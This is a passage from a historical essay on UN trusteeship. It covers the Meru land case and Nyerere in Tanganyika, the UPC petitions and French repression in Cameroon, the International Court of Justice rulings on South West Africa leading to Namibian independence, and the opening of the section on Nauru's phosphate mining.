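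The Fourth Committee recommended that Britain return Ngare-Nanyuki immediately. In the full Assembly on 21 December, the British minister Selwyn Lloyd said his government was under "no obligation to obey" such resolutions and would not carry this one out. The UN General Assembly's *Plenary Meeting* (1952) records the debate. Lloyd compared the eviction to compulsory purchase in Britain, where the state takes private land for housing, roads and airfields. Guatemala's delegate made the better argument, accepting that governments could expropriate land but saying that a competent authority had to weigh the merits first. Mathieson could cite approval by Tanganyika's Legislative Council, including its African members, but the government had appointed those members, and they voted after the evictions.

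Twenty-eight states voted to return the land and twenty voted against, which left the proposal four votes short of the required two-thirds. A milder draft, which Britain had promised not to oppose, would have repeated the Trusteeship Council's regrets, called for compensation and proposed an experimental farm to train the Meru in cattle-raising. It also failed, in a 21 to 21 tie. Many of the Meru's supporters voted against it because they thought it would endorse the eviction, and the Dutch delegate blamed them for leaving the Meru with nothing. His criticism had some merit on compensation, but the Council had already recommended that in July.

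The ranchers stayed, and in December 1953 an MP asked about a new petition in which the Meru Citizens Union accused officials of destroying coffee trees and banana plants along a settler's boundary. According to Hansard (1953), the colonial secretary answered that the settler was evicting squatters from land he had owned for over thirty years.

Japhet's journey had more effect on Tanganyikan politics than on Meru land. A later opinion piece in The Citizen, *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, connects the journey to his work with leaders of the Tanganyika African Association, the country's main African political body. The Council's resolution left the Meru without their land, and the Assembly passed no resolution, but the article says the United Nations passed one in the Meru's favour and the British ignored it. The story that the world had agreed with the Meru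 was useful to a nationalist movement.

### Nyerere and the timetable

In July 1954 Julius Nyerere, a schoolteacher, and his colleagues turned the Association into a party, the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU). A visiting mission arrived a few weeks later. Hansard (1955) lists its members as Reid of New Zealand, who chaired it, Eguizabal of El Salvador, Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. The mission proposed a timetable for self-government, which it thought Tanganyika could reach within twenty to twenty-five years, perhaps sooner. Reid disagreed with setting dates.

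Britain objected strongly to the twenty-five-year timetable for self-government, though it now looks very cautious. Britain did not want to commit itself to a date, and it was trying to give Europeans, Asians and Africans equal numbers of seats in Tanganyika's legislature, although Africans were about 98 per cent of the population. Setting a date would have raised the question of which group would govern.

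The US government also opposed the timetable, although an American had helped write it. According to a memorandum he drafted, Benjamin Gerig, who handled trusteeship at the State Department, wanted Sears to meet Interior and Defense department officials who worried about how such questions affected American territories. On 25 February 1955 Sears told the Council that his views differed somewhat from his government's.

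Nyerere spoke to the Council on 7 March. He supported the mission's proposals and asked for a declaration that Tanganyika would develop as a primarily African country. He did not demand immediate independence, which made it hard to present him as an extremist. The Tanganyika government sent a European, an Asian and an African to New York to argue against the timetable.

Britain got its way that spring. The colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told Parliament in May that the Council had not endorsed the mission's main political recommendations, "in particular the proposal to establish a time-table", according to Hansard (1955). But the Council later approved a request for "intermediate target dates" in Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi over British and Belgian opposition, this time with American support. Sears remarked in a letter that the United States had merely asked the British to consider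 a course of action on a subject their Colonial Office treated as "sacrosanct".

Nyerere gave up his teaching post soon after he came home from New York and worked for TANU full time. He returned to New York to address the Fourth Committee in December 1956. Early in 1957 the Tanganyika government banned him from speaking at public meetings, but that June he spoke to the Trusteeship Council again.

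Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, seven years after the mission's visit. TANU had won almost every contested seat in two elections by then, and Britain was leaving most of its African colonies, including ones the Council had never supervised. The United Nations gave Nyerere an audience to which Britain had to answer and a legal argument that British rule in Tanganyika was temporary, but it did not set the date of independence.

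### The Cameroon petitions

France governed the larger part of the former German colony of Kamerun and meant to keep it in the French Union, the postwar name for the French empire. The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), a party founded in 1948 by trade unionists and other activists, wanted independence and reunification with the part under British rule. Its secretary-general, Ruben Um Nyobè, addressed the Fourth Committee in December 1952 and returned in 1953 and 1954.

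France said the UPC was a small communist group. In July 1952 its special representative for Cameroon, Watier, told the Trusteeship Council that most of the petitions the Soviet delegate had quoted came from a tiny minority, and that France's explanations had already refuted much of what the petitions alleged (UN Trusteeship Council, *Onzième session, 451e séance*, 1952). Those explanations were weak as a refutation because they came from the accused government.

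That December the French delegate, Léon Pignon, told the General Assembly that he had deliberately said nothing in the Fourth Committee about the substance of the Cameroonians' complaints because he thought only the Trusteeship Council was competent to hear them. Another delegate had argued in the autumn that a hearing was premature, because the petitioners could soon talk to a visiting mission. In each UN body, France and its supporters could argue that a different one should deal with the matter. The Assembly passed a resolution on Cameroon by 48 votes to 1, but first removed the word "special" from its request for a special report by the Council. The vote to keep the word was 28 to 17, short of the two-thirds required.

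The Franco-Cameroonian Commission, a group of fourteen historians from both countries chaired by Karine Ramondy, reported in January 2025 on what France had done out of public view. President Emmanuel Macron had announced the commission on a visit to Yaoundé in 2022. A summary of its findings, *France's involvement and engagement in suppressing independence and opposition movements in Cameroon*, describes a French policy, aided by the American consulate in Paris, of obstructing UPC members who tried to travel to New York, though this rarely worked. France also arranged for friendly Cameroonian parties to send petitions contradicting the UPC's, and its officials closely supervised the visiting missions of 1949 and 1952.

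Roland Pré, a fierce anti-communist, arrived as high commissioner in January 1955. In the second half of May, fighting broke out between UPC supporters, their opponents and the police in Douala, Yaoundé and several rural districts. The official death toll was 26. On 13 July the French government banned the UPC and its women's and youth organisations under a 1936 law against armed militias. Many activists went into hiding or crossed into the British Cameroons.

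UPC supporters kept writing to the United Nations. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Refugees in the Bush Concerning the Cameroons under French Administration* (1955), which gives an address across the border, describes a "dastardly war" by colonialists who had come, "so they say, to civilize us". Another group sent the minutes of its local committee's tenth meeting, which recorded twelve people present. The UPC's village committees evidently saw writing to the UN as ordinary party business.

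Nobody seems to have kept a full account of what happened to these petitions. Éduscol, the French education ministry's website for teachers, has a map based on the commission's work that puts their number at 50,000. Judging by the UN's own numbering, few of them got individual attention. In the series for French Cameroon, a protest against Pré that the Secretariat circulated on 22 June 1955 is number 647, and the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from the Boupe II Committee* (1955), circulated on 19 October, is number 811. At that rate the Secretariat would have needed about a century to number 50,000 petitions, so it must have handled most of them in bulk or not at all. In January 1957 it was still preparing working papers on the Cameroon petitions for the Standing Committee.

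A visiting mission under the Haitian diplomat Max Dorsinville toured the territory in October and November 1955, just after the ban. The mission was the United Nations' best chance to establish what had happened in May while witnesses' memories were fresh. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the commission describes it as "bound hand and foot" to the will of the colonial authorities.

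In December 1956, the UPC's armed wing tried to disrupt elections in the part of Cameroon that France governed under a trusteeship agreement. The French army responded with what historians have called a war of decolonisation. Soldiers killed unarmed civilians at Ékité on the night of 31 December, and army operations around Éséka that winter killed almost 300 people. In the Sanaga-Maritime region, officers who had fought in Indochina forced villagers into "regroupment" camps to cut them off from the rebels. A French patrol killed Um Nyobè there on 13 September 1958.

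By then France had adopted two of the UPC's aims, independence and reunification, and backed a prime minister it preferred, Ahmadou Ahidjo, to pursue them. The last visiting mission, in October 1958, saw what the commission calls a "Potemkin village" and supported Ahidjo. UPC leaders asked the General Assembly for an amnesty and new elections before independence, but in March 1959 the Assembly agreed to end the trusteeship without requiring new elections. Cameroon became independent on 1 January 1960. French troops went on fighting the UPC for Ahidjo's government, which became a dictatorship.

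Mimi Mefo Info reported that the Cameroonian historian Victor Julius Ngoh told state radio he was not comfortable with the commission and saw "loopholes" in its methods. He questioned its impartiality, which is reasonable because two governments set it up. But its findings on the United Nations are mostly unfavourable to the French state, which had no obvious reason to want them. Macron acknowledged in 2025 that France had used repressive violence in Cameroon, though JURIST's *France acknowledges use of 'repressive violence' in Cameroon* notes that he did not apologise.

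### Did petitioning help?

The historian Meredith Terretta has worked through the Cameroon petitions in the UN's archives. Her *Petitioning for Our Rights, Fighting for Our Nation* (2013), a study of the UPC's women's organisation, makes the best case that petitioning mattered even when the Council did nothing. The organisation's members wrote about police raids, ruined crops and market regulations, and connected these to the demand for independence. Women who could not write dictated to those who could. Petitioning built the movement because people had to meet, agree on what was wrong and decide who was responsible before they could send a petition.

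The disappointment in the title of Terretta's 2012 article, *"We Had Been Fooled into Thinking that the UN Watches over the Entire World"*, supports the view that the petition procedure absorbed complaints. Petitioning took time and money, and it turned political demands into paperwork. The Meru spent more than a year going from one body to another while settlers moved their cattle onto the land. The UPC had put its hopes in international law since 1948, but after the ban it had little to show for them.

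The Council did not cause the war in Cameroon and had no power to stop it, but it could have declared that banning the territory's main nationalist party was incompatible with the "freely expressed wishes" of the people. The Assembly could also have insisted on elections before ending the trusteeship. France could have defied the Council's declaration, but it would have found a demand for elections harder to ignore because it needed the Assembly's agreement to end the trusteeship on schedule.

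The two territories differed most in what petitioners could do when they got home. Britain harassed TANU and closed some of its branches but never banned the party across Tanganyika, so Nyerere could use a speech in New York to recruit members and eventually win votes. Um Nyobè faced prosecution when he returned from the United Nations, and by the summer of 1955 he was in hiding near the village where he was born.

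## South West Africa: forty years of trying to enforce the trust

South Africa rejected United Nations supervision of South West Africa outright, whereas France had accepted it for Cameroon and found ways around it. South Africa was the only state still holding a Class B or C mandate after 1945 that refused to make a trusteeship agreement. The dispute led to six rulings by the International Court of Justice and a war of more than twenty years. The territory became independent as Namibia in 1990.

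### South Africa asks for the territory

In 1946 South Africa expected the United Nations to let it annex South West Africa. That January it told the General Assembly that it would consult the territory's European and African inhabitants and then submit its decision "for judgment". In April it told the League's last Assembly that it would seek recognition of the territory as part of the Union and would meanwhile continue to govern it "in accordance with the obligations of the Mandate". The International Court of Justice's *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) reproduces these promises.

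Officials consulted Africans through meetings with chiefs and headmen, without a secret ballot. They reported 208,850 people in favour of joining the Union, 33,520 against and 56,790 not consulted. Hosea Kutako and other Herero leaders opposed annexation and wanted to tell the United Nations so, but South Africa would not let them travel. Michael Scott, an Anglican priest, took their petitions to New York and spoke for them there in 1949.

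The Assembly refused the annexation on 14 December 1946. It reasoned that the African inhabitants were not yet politically developed enough to give a considered opinion on such a question, an argument more often used to justify foreign rule than to prevent it.

South Africa dropped its plan to formally incorporate the territory and sent the United Nations one report. The National Party won power in 1948, and the following year the government stopped reporting and gave the territory's white voters six seats in the South African parliament. It now argued that the mandate had lapsed when the League dissolved. *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) dates this argument to 1946, but in its statements that year South Africa treated the mandate as still in force.

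The territory already had reserves and pass laws. The new government added apartheid, the system of compulsory racial separation it was building at home. In December 1959 police in Windhoek, the capital, shot dead at least eleven people during protests against the removal of black residents to a new township. In 1964 a government commission proposed dividing the country into ethnic "homelands" covering about 40 per cent of the land. White people, about a seventh of the population, would have kept a slightly larger share, and the diamond fields would have stayed under government control.

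### The opinion of 1950

The table lists the Court's rulings. Four were advisory opinions, which advise a UN body on the law but do not bind states. The 1962 and 1966 rulings were judgments in a lawsuit, which bind the states that are parties to it.

| Year | Question | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Did South Africa still have duties under the mandate, and did it answer to the United Nations? | Yes | 12–2 |
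| 1950 | Did it have to place the territory under trusteeship? | No | 8–6 |
| 1955 | Could the General Assembly decide on reports and petitions by a two-thirds vote? | Yes | Unanimous |
| 1956 | Could a UN committee hear petitioners in person? | Yes | 8–5 |
| 1962 | Could Ethiopia and Liberia's case against South Africa go ahead? | Yes | 8–7 |
| 1966 | Did they have a legal interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants? | No | 7–7, then the President's casting vote |
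| 1971 | Was South Africa's presence illegal? | Yes | 13–2 |
| 1971 | Did UN members have to avoid recognising or supporting it? | Yes | 11–4 |

In 1950 the judges rejected the claim that the mandate had lapsed. They reasoned that South Africa's authority over the territory came only from the mandate, so if the mandate had ended, that authority had ended too. South Africa therefore could not keep its rights under the mandate while denying its duties.

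The judges then divided those duties into two groups. The duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being had never depended on the League's existence, so it clearly survived. It was harder to show that the duty to report to a supervisor survived because, as the Court admitted, nobody had expressly transferred the League Council's role to the United Nations. The Court relied on the need for supervision, the League's final resolution about the mandates, and Article 80 of the Charter, which preserved the inhabitants' rights. It reasoned that those rights would be worthless if nobody checked on them. It concluded that the General Assembly should take over supervision, but should be no stricter than the League had been.

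McNair and John Read, a Canadian judge, disagreed about the transfer. Their textual argument had some force, because Article 80 preserves existing rights, and a clause of that kind would be an unusual way to appoint a new supervisor. The majority's reading fits the system's purpose better, since otherwise a mandatory could have escaped scrutiny once the League was dissolved.

The majority held that South Africa had no duty to place the territory under trusteeship. Under the Charter, states "may" place territories under the system by agreement, and an agreement requires consent. The majority accepted that the drafters had expected every mandatory to make such an agreement, but held that this expectation did not create a duty. The Court unanimously held, however, that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone. In support, the judges cited South Africa's own submission of the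 question to the Assembly in 1946.

The Assembly accepted the opinion, but South Africa did not. According to the United Nations' *Special Report of the Committee on South West Africa* (1957), South Africa offered instead to make a new arrangement with the three remaining Allied powers, Britain, France and the United States, under which any two of them could take South Africa to the Court. South Africa would then have answered to those three countries rather than to an Assembly full of its critics, and the United Nations turned the offer down.

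### Supervision without South Africa

In 1953 the Assembly set up a Committee on South West Africa to do the work of the Permanent Mandates Commission. South Africa sent it no reports, forwarded no petitions and supplied no official to question. It also argued that the United Nations was exceeding the limit the Court had set in 1950.

The first argument was about voting. South Africa had been able to veto the League Council's decisions on its mandate, and it complained that a two-thirds vote in the Assembly was a heavier form of supervision. In *Voting Procedure on Questions Relating to Reports and Petitions* (1955), the International Court of Justice replied that the limit on supervision concerned what a supervisor could demand, not how it voted. The Charter had created the Assembly, so the Assembly had to vote as the Charter prescribed.

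Helge Klaestad, the Norwegian judge, reached the same result more candidly. He knew of no case in which the League Council had adopted a resolution on a report or petition against the mandatory's vote, so he accepted that South Africa had lost a veto. But he reasoned that its legal burden was no heavier, because the Assembly could only recommend. This defence of the new system was uncomfortable, since it meant that the United Nations could outvote South Africa only because the vote did not bind South Africa. Hersch Lauterpacht, the British judge, thought that a state which kept ignoring such recommendations might eventually cross an "imperceptible line between impropriety and illegality".

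The League had never heard petitioners in person. The majority of the International Court of Justice held in *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956) that the Assembly had inherited all the League Council's powers, including those the Council had never used. It added that hearings could help South Africa, because a committee with no other evidence might accept written accusations without testing them.

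Namibians were already petitioning the United Nations. In the late 1950s Andimba Toivo ya Toivo, a worker in Cape Town, sent a tape-recorded petition to New York inside a hollowed-out copy of *Treasure Island*, and the authorities expelled him from the city. Mburumba Kerina and Jariretundu Kozonguizi, who were abroad, spoke to UN committees in person. They gave the United Nations a much better picture of the territory, but the hearings did not make South Africa answer.

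### Finding someone who could sue

In 1957 the Assembly asked its committee what legal action anyone could take. Only states can be parties to a case before the Court, so the committee concluded that the United Nations could not sue South Africa. The same rule excluded the people of South West Africa, since they had no state.

The best route was Article 7 of the mandate, in which South Africa had agreed that "any dispute whatever" with another League member about the mandate's provisions would go to the Permanent Court if negotiation failed. The International Court of Justice had since taken over that role. The committee had little doubt that states which had belonged to the League at its end, and had since joined the United Nations, could still use the clause.

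Ethiopia and Liberia met this description. They filed their cases on 4 November 1960 with the support of other independent African states. They accused South Africa of practising apartheid, neglecting the inhabitants' welfare, building military bases, withholding reports and petitions, and trying to change the mandate without consent. A judgment in their favour would bind South Africa, and if it disobeyed, they could go to the Security Council.

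In the *South West Africa Cases (Ethiopia v. South Africa; Liberia v. South Africa)* (1962), South Africa raised four objections before the International Court of Justice could consider apartheid. It first argued that the mandate was no longer a treaty in force and then, late in the hearings, that it might never have been one. The majority answered that the mandate was an international agreement whatever its title. South Africa next argued that the League had no members because it no longer existed. The majority rejected this literal reading of "Member" because the Court had been meant to serve as the "final bulwark" of the inhabitants' protection when the League Council could not act.

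South Africa's third objection, the important one, was that there was no real dispute, because its treatment of the inhabitants did not affect any material interest of Ethiopia or Liberia. The majority held that League members had a legal interest in whether a mandatory kept its obligations to the inhabitants. South Africa's last objection was that negotiation might still settle the matter, but years of talks at the United Nations had reached a deadlock. The case went ahead by one vote.

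### Dismissed after nearly six years

The Court held almost a hundred public sittings in 1965, during which Ethiopia and Liberia changed their approach. To avoid a long fight over conditions in the territory, they accepted South Africa's factual account and argued that official discrimination by race was illegal whatever its motives or results. South Africa called witnesses to say that separate development suited the territory's different peoples. It also invited the judges to visit and see conditions for themselves, but they declined, as Bishop notes in an American digest of the case.

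On 18 July 1966 the International Court of Justice dismissed Ethiopia and Liberia's claims without deciding whether apartheid broke the mandate. Its judgment, *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* (1966), distinguished two kinds of provision. Some gave League members rights of their own that they could enforce in court, such as the right of their missionaries to enter the territory. Others, called the conduct provisions, governed how the mandatory treated the inhabitants. The Court held that a mandatory answered for its conduct to the League through its Council, not to each member separately, so Ethiopia and Liberia could not sue over apartheid.

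The judges had serious arguments. A clause that sends disputes to a court usually determines where parties can bring existing claims and does not create new ones. The League had worked by discussion and persuasion, and it is hard to believe that the mandatories of 1920 meant to let any of some forty other governments challenge their whole administration in court. No League member had ever brought a case about the treatment of inhabitants. The judges accepted that every state might care about the sacred trust, but held that a moral concern becomes a legal right only when the law gives it that form. They refused to recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest.

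The judges also had to explain why the 1962 judgment had not settled the matter. They said it had decided only whether the Court could hear the dispute, not whether the applicants had a right to the remedy they wanted. This was technically possible but unconvincing, because South Africa had argued in 1962 that the applicants lacked a material interest, and the Court had answered that argument.

The result owed much to changes on the bench. *The World Court The Implications of the S.-West Africa Judgment*, a newspaper analysis published that week, pointed out that six of the seven judges who dismissed the case had voted against hearing it in 1962. One judge from the 1962 majority had died and another was ill. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, who had since joined the Court, did not sit. He later said that the President, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, had pressed him to withdraw because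 the applicants had once considered appointing him as their own judge. Spender broke the resulting tie by casting a second vote. The Mexican judge Luis Padilla Nervo, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Padilla Nervo*, called the outcome a "technical or statutory majority".

### Three dissents

Philip Jessup, the American judge, called the judgment "completely unfounded in law". He argued that states had often held legal interests in matters that caused them no direct harm. The treaties protecting minorities after the First World War let members of the League Council go to court on behalf of people in another country. Under the constitution of the International Labour Organization, one member could complain of another's labour practices. Ghana had done so in 1961 over forced labour in Portuguese Africa, without claiming that any Ghanaian had suffered.

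Jessup also thought that a court could decide whether apartheid promoted the inhabitants' well-being. It could apply the standards of the international community, which had repeatedly condemned apartheid, instead of substituting its own taste for the mandatory's. He was more cautious than the applicants about declaring a general rule against racial distinctions.

Kotaro Tanaka of Japan accepted such a rule. The legal site swarb's *South West Africa Cases (Ethiopia v South Africa) (Liberia v South Africa)* quotes his conclusion that non-discrimination by race had become "a rule of customary international law". Tanaka did not think equality required identical treatment. A state might provide separate schools for a minority that wanted to preserve its language, but such differences had to be reasonable and the minority had to be free to refuse them. Apartheid assigned people to groups by race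 and gave them no choice, and South Africa's intentions, even if good, could not make that lawful.

*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Wellington Koo* concentrates on the wording and history of Article 7. Koo had been a Chinese delegate at the Paris Peace Conference in 1919. The article covered any dispute about "the provisions" of the mandate. If its drafters had been thinking only of missionaries, he wrote, they could have named Article 5, which dealt with missionaries. Quoting a Chinese proverb, he asked why anyone would write such a long essay on such a small subject.

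Koo also explained that the League might have needed a court because a mandatory could block a decision in the Council, and only a lawsuit by another member could then overcome its refusal. He pointed out that even McNair and Read had thought in 1950 that former League members kept a legal interest in the mandate.

Koo's evidence from the drafting history is less one-sided than he suggests. The United States had proposed the clause in 1919, and Britain and France had accepted recourse to a court in principle but objected to letting individuals use it. This shows that they wanted some judicial control but were wary of who might start a case. Koo's argument from the text is stronger, because the majority had to confine "any dispute whatever" to a small part of the mandate.

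### A trust that nobody could enforce

In English law, a charitable trust may exist to relieve poverty without any particular poor person being entitled to sue if the trustees misuse the money, so the attorney general can take them to court on the public's behalf. The mandates had no equivalent official. Neither the inhabitants nor the United Nations could sue, and after 1966 a state could sue only for itself.

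The majority replied that the League Council could have asked the Court for an advisory opinion, and that judges could not fill a gap in the system just because the result was unsatisfactory. But an advisory opinion would not have bound South Africa, which had already ignored three. The majority's caution would have been easier to defend if the inhabitants had had another court to go to. Its reading left no one able to enforce the most important promises in the mandate.

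In 1970, in an unrelated case about a Canadian company with an electricity business in Spain, the Court remarked that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole, and that every state has a legal interest in them. Its examples included protection from racial discrimination. Lawyers have generally taken this as a retreat from its 1966 judgment, although it did not help Ethiopia and Liberia.

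The judgment caused outrage in Africa and Asia. Pakistan's delegate told the Asian-African legal organisation AALCO that his government was "thoroughly disappointed", while admitting that he had not read the full text. The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face* says that many states threatened to leave the Court. In November 1966 the United Nations elected judges from Nigeria, Lebanon and the Philippines, and Australia lost its place on the bench.

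The South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), the main liberation movement, announced after the judgment that Namibians would have to free themselves by force. On 26 August South African police attacked SWAPO's base at Omugulugwombashe, in the north, in the first battle of the war. The judgment had badly weakened the argument for waiting, but it did not cause the war, since SWAPO had already been training fighters for several years.

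### The Assembly ends the mandate

On 27 October 1966 the General Assembly adopted resolution 2145, which declared that South Africa had failed to fulfil its obligations and had in fact disavowed the mandate. The resolution therefore ended the mandate and made the United Nations directly responsible for the territory. The vote was 114 to 2, with South Africa and Portugal against and Britain, France and Malawi abstaining.

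No international body had dismissed a mandatory before, and the Assembly had no soldiers to remove South Africa. In 1967 it created an eleven-member council to govern the territory until independence, but South Africa would not let the members in. The following year the Assembly renamed the territory Namibia, after the Namib desert on its coast.

South Africa went on governing the territory regardless. In 1967 it passed a Terrorism Act, applied it retroactively, and tried 37 Namibians under it in Pretoria. Toivo, one of the defendants, told the court that they were Namibians, not South Africans, and did not recognise South Africa's right to govern them. The judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison. More than forty years earlier, in *Rex v. Christian*, another South African court had treated the mandate as sufficient authority to punish a rebel, but South Africa now claimed that authority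 without the mandate.

The Security Council endorsed the Assembly's decision in 1969. In January 1970, in resolution 276, it declared South Africa's continued presence illegal, and that July it asked the Court what legal consequences this had for other states.

### The opinion of 1971

Zafrulla Khan was now President of the Court. According to the headnotes of the International Court of Justice's *Continued Presence of South Africa in Namibia (South West Africa)*, the judges first considered whether anyone could revoke a mandate, then turned to the Assembly's decision to end this one. South Africa argued that the Covenant gave no such power, that the Assembly could only make recommendations, and that no court had found it guilty of a breach.

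The majority started from the rule in treaty law that if one party commits a serious breach, the other may end the agreement unless the treaty excludes this. The mandate was silent on the point, so the rule applied. The majority also held that the Assembly, which usually makes recommendations, can make effective decisions in particular cases, and that it could do so here because it had inherited the supervisor's role. Requiring South Africa's consent would have let the wrongdoer decide whether it could stay.

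Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice of Britain, who had been part of the 1966 majority, wrote a long dissent. He thought that the founders of the system had deliberately given the League no power to revoke a mandate, so the United Nations could not have inherited that power. The history supports him, since the drafters of 1919 had dropped Wilson's proposal for such a power. The majority answered that leaving out an express power does not abolish a general rule about serious breaches. That argument is reasonable, but it would probably have surprised the drafters of Article 22.

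Fitzmaurice's objection that the Assembly had acted as both accuser and judge also had some merit. But there was no judicial finding partly because of the 1966 judgment, which he had supported. If states could not bring the case to court, and political bodies could not act without a court ruling, then no breach could have had consequences.

South Africa offered further evidence about its policies and proposed a plebiscite supervised jointly by South Africa and the Court, but the judges declined both. They thought South Africa's own laws were enough to prove official racial discrimination, which they called a "flagrant violation" of the Charter's purposes. They declined the plebiscite because a vote held under an administration with no right to be there could not make that administration lawful.

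The judges interpreted Article 22 by the law of 1971 rather than that of 1919. They reasoned that the meaning of "well-being and development" had always been open to change, and that decolonisation had since made self-determination the goal of the sacred trust. The Nation calls this one of the most famous statements in the Court's history. Their interpretation also removed the old ranking of peoples from the mandate, since a Class C territory now had the same right to independence as any other.

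The Court told UN members not to make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, and to avoid dealings that might strengthen its hold there. It made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because refusing to recognise these would hurt the people the rule was meant to protect. The Court returned to this reasoning in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank and its 2024 opinion on Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. In both, it told states not to recognise or assist an illegal situation.

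South Africa rejected the 1971 opinion and Britain disagreed with it, while the United States accepted its main conclusions. In Namibia, the leaders of the two largest black Lutheran churches responded to the opinion within days, writing to the South African prime minister, John Vorster, that his government had failed to respect their people's human rights. That December more than 13,000 contract workers went on strike, closing mines and stopping much of the railway. Their main grievance was the labour system, which tied men to an employer and kept them from their families for a year or more. But the opinion had also given people a reason to think that the government had no right to enforce that system.

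### The Council for Namibia and its decree

The UN Council for Namibia worked mainly from New York. It issued travel documents, represented Namibia in international organisations and set up an institute in Zambia to train future officials. As a government it had almost no powers, though the training proved useful later.

The Council's boldest act was Decree No. 1 for the Protection of the Natural Resources of Namibia, issued on 27 September 1974. The decree barred anyone from mining, taking or exporting the country's resources without the Council's permission, and declared licences from South Africa void. It also allowed the Council to seize goods exported without its consent, and a future Namibian government to claim damages from violators. In effect, the Council was trying to apply the old rule that a trustee may not profit from trust property or let others strip it.

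The decree needed national courts to enforce it. Britain and other Western governments did not accept that the Council could make law. The Rössing uranium mine, run by the British company Rio Tinto-Zinc, opened in 1976 and kept selling uranium abroad. In 1987 the Council sued the enrichment company Urenco and the Dutch state in a Dutch court over Namibian uranium, but Namibia became independent before the court ruled on the decree. The new government wanted the mine's revenue and jobs, so it kept Rössing open and did not pursue the claim for damages.

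The decree made some buyers and investors more nervous, and campaigners used it to embarrass companies. But it came too late and had too little power to protect the resources.

The Assembly also took sides in 1976 by recognising SWAPO as the "sole and authentic" representative of the Namibian people before they had been able to vote. SWAPO clearly had wide support, but it also imprisoned hundreds of its own members in Angola on accusations of spying, tortured many of them and never accounted for some. Families who asked the United Nations for help got little. The Council for Namibia was supposed to act for all the inhabitants, but it was badly placed to investigate the movement it was promoting as their government.

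### War and resolution 435

After Portugal left Angola in 1975, SWAPO gained bases along Namibia's northern border, South African troops invaded Angola, and Cuba sent soldiers to defend the new government there. In May 1978 South African forces attacked a SWAPO camp at Cassinga in southern Angola and killed about 600 people. South Africa called it a military base, while SWAPO called it a refugee camp. The camp had fighters in it, but many of the dead were women and children.

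The United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Canada were meanwhile negotiating a settlement. They had blocked tougher sanctions on South Africa and needed something else to offer African governments. Their plan, which the Security Council adopted as resolution 435 on 29 September 1978, provided for a ceasefire, a reduction of South African forces and the election of an assembly to write a constitution. As a compromise, South Africa would keep running the country during the vote, although its occupation was illegal. Its administrator would organise the election, but a UN special representative had to be satisfied at each stage that it was fair.

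South Africa accepted the plan in principle but avoided carrying it out for ten years. It held its own election in December 1978, which SWAPO boycotted, and tried to build up a friendly local government. From 1981 the Reagan administration made Namibian independence conditional on the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. The American negotiator, Chester Crocker, thought South Africa would never leave without this concession. His critics replied that the Cubans had no connection with the mandate and that he had given South Africa an excuse to stay. Both may have been right, since the bargain eventually worked but Namibians waited most of a decade for it.

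By 1988 South Africa's advance in Angola had stalled around the town of Cuito Cuanavale, Cuban troops had moved close to the Namibian border, and white conscripts were dying in a war the public was tired of. Sanctions and the withdrawal of foreign loans had hurt the South African economy. The Soviet Union also wanted to end its expensive commitments in Africa. On 22 December Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an agreement in New York that set 1 April 1989 as the date to begin implementing resolution 435.

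The UN plan nearly failed on the first day. SWAPO fighters crossed from Angola, apparently expecting to gather at UN bases, but the plan provided no such bases for them inside Namibia. Few UN troops had arrived, because the major powers had argued over the budget. The UN special representative, Martti Ahtisaari, agreed to let South African units leave their barracks, and those units killed about 300 of the fighters in nine days.

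The rest went surprisingly well. About 8,000 UN soldiers, police and civilians served in the operation, tens of thousands of exiles came home, and about 97 per cent of registered voters took part in the election that November. SWAPO won 57 per cent of the vote and 41 of 72 seats, short of the two-thirds it needed to write the constitution alone, so it had to negotiate with the other parties. They agreed on a text within three months, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990.

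### What the law contributed

South Africa left when it did because the fighting in Angola and sanctions had made staying harder, and diplomacy had given it a way to leave. Its legal position was no worse in 1988 than in 1971, so the law did not determine the timing. By common estimates, more than 20,000 people had died in the war.

The law had more influence on what South Africa could leave behind. No other state accepted that South Africa was sovereign over the territory or recognised the governments it set up there, so rule by its local allies could not become a lasting substitute for independence. Even the Western powers, which were reluctant to punish South Africa, based their plan on UN-controlled elections for the whole territory. South Africa could have divided the territory into homelands much more easily if it had been sovereign there.

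The history of Walvis Bay suggests that the mandate made a real difference on the rest of the coast. Britain had annexed the port in 1878, before Germany arrived, so it was never part of the German colony or, legally, of the mandate. South Africa governed it with the surrounding territory for decades, and the people there had much the same claim to self-determination as other Namibians. But when South Africa left Namibia in 1990, it kept Walvis Bay, the country's only deep-water harbour, and did not hand it over until 1994, as apartheid was ending.

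Namibians received no compensation from South Africa for the breach of the trust, and no court ordered any. The new state even inherited the debts that South Africa's administration had incurred in its name. After taking office in 1994, Nelson Mandela's government agreed to cancel them.

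## Nauru: phosphate mining by the trustees and the 1989 case against Australia

In 1989, two decades after independence, Nauru sued Australia over land ruined by phosphate mining. No court ever decided what South Africa owed Namibians, but the people of Nauru came closer to getting such a decision. Their island, eight square miles of coral just south of the equator, held one of the world's richest deposits of phosphate, the raw material of a fertiliser that Australian and New Zealand farms badly needed. Britain, Australia and New Zealand held the mandate, owned the mine and bought most of what it produced.

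### The 1919 agreement

A mainly British company began shipping phosphate from Nauru in 1907, when the island was a German colony. Albert Ellis, who had found the deposit, recalled that German officials supplied the land and that the company never had to negotiate with the Nauruans directly. Landowners received a halfpenny a ton. Australian troops occupied the island in 1914.

In May 1919 the Australian cabinet cabled its prime minister, William Hughes, in Paris that Nauru was "the one island whose receipts exceed its expenditure" and that Australian farming depended on cheap phosphate. When Hughes could not get the mandate for Australia alone, he proposed refusing to sign the peace treaty. His treasurer talked him out of it, warning that people would say Australia was grabbing a valuable asset. The United Nations' *Report on Nauru* (1965), written by a visiting mission, reprints these cables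 in an annex by Helen Hughes, an economist at the Australian National University who advised the Nauruans.

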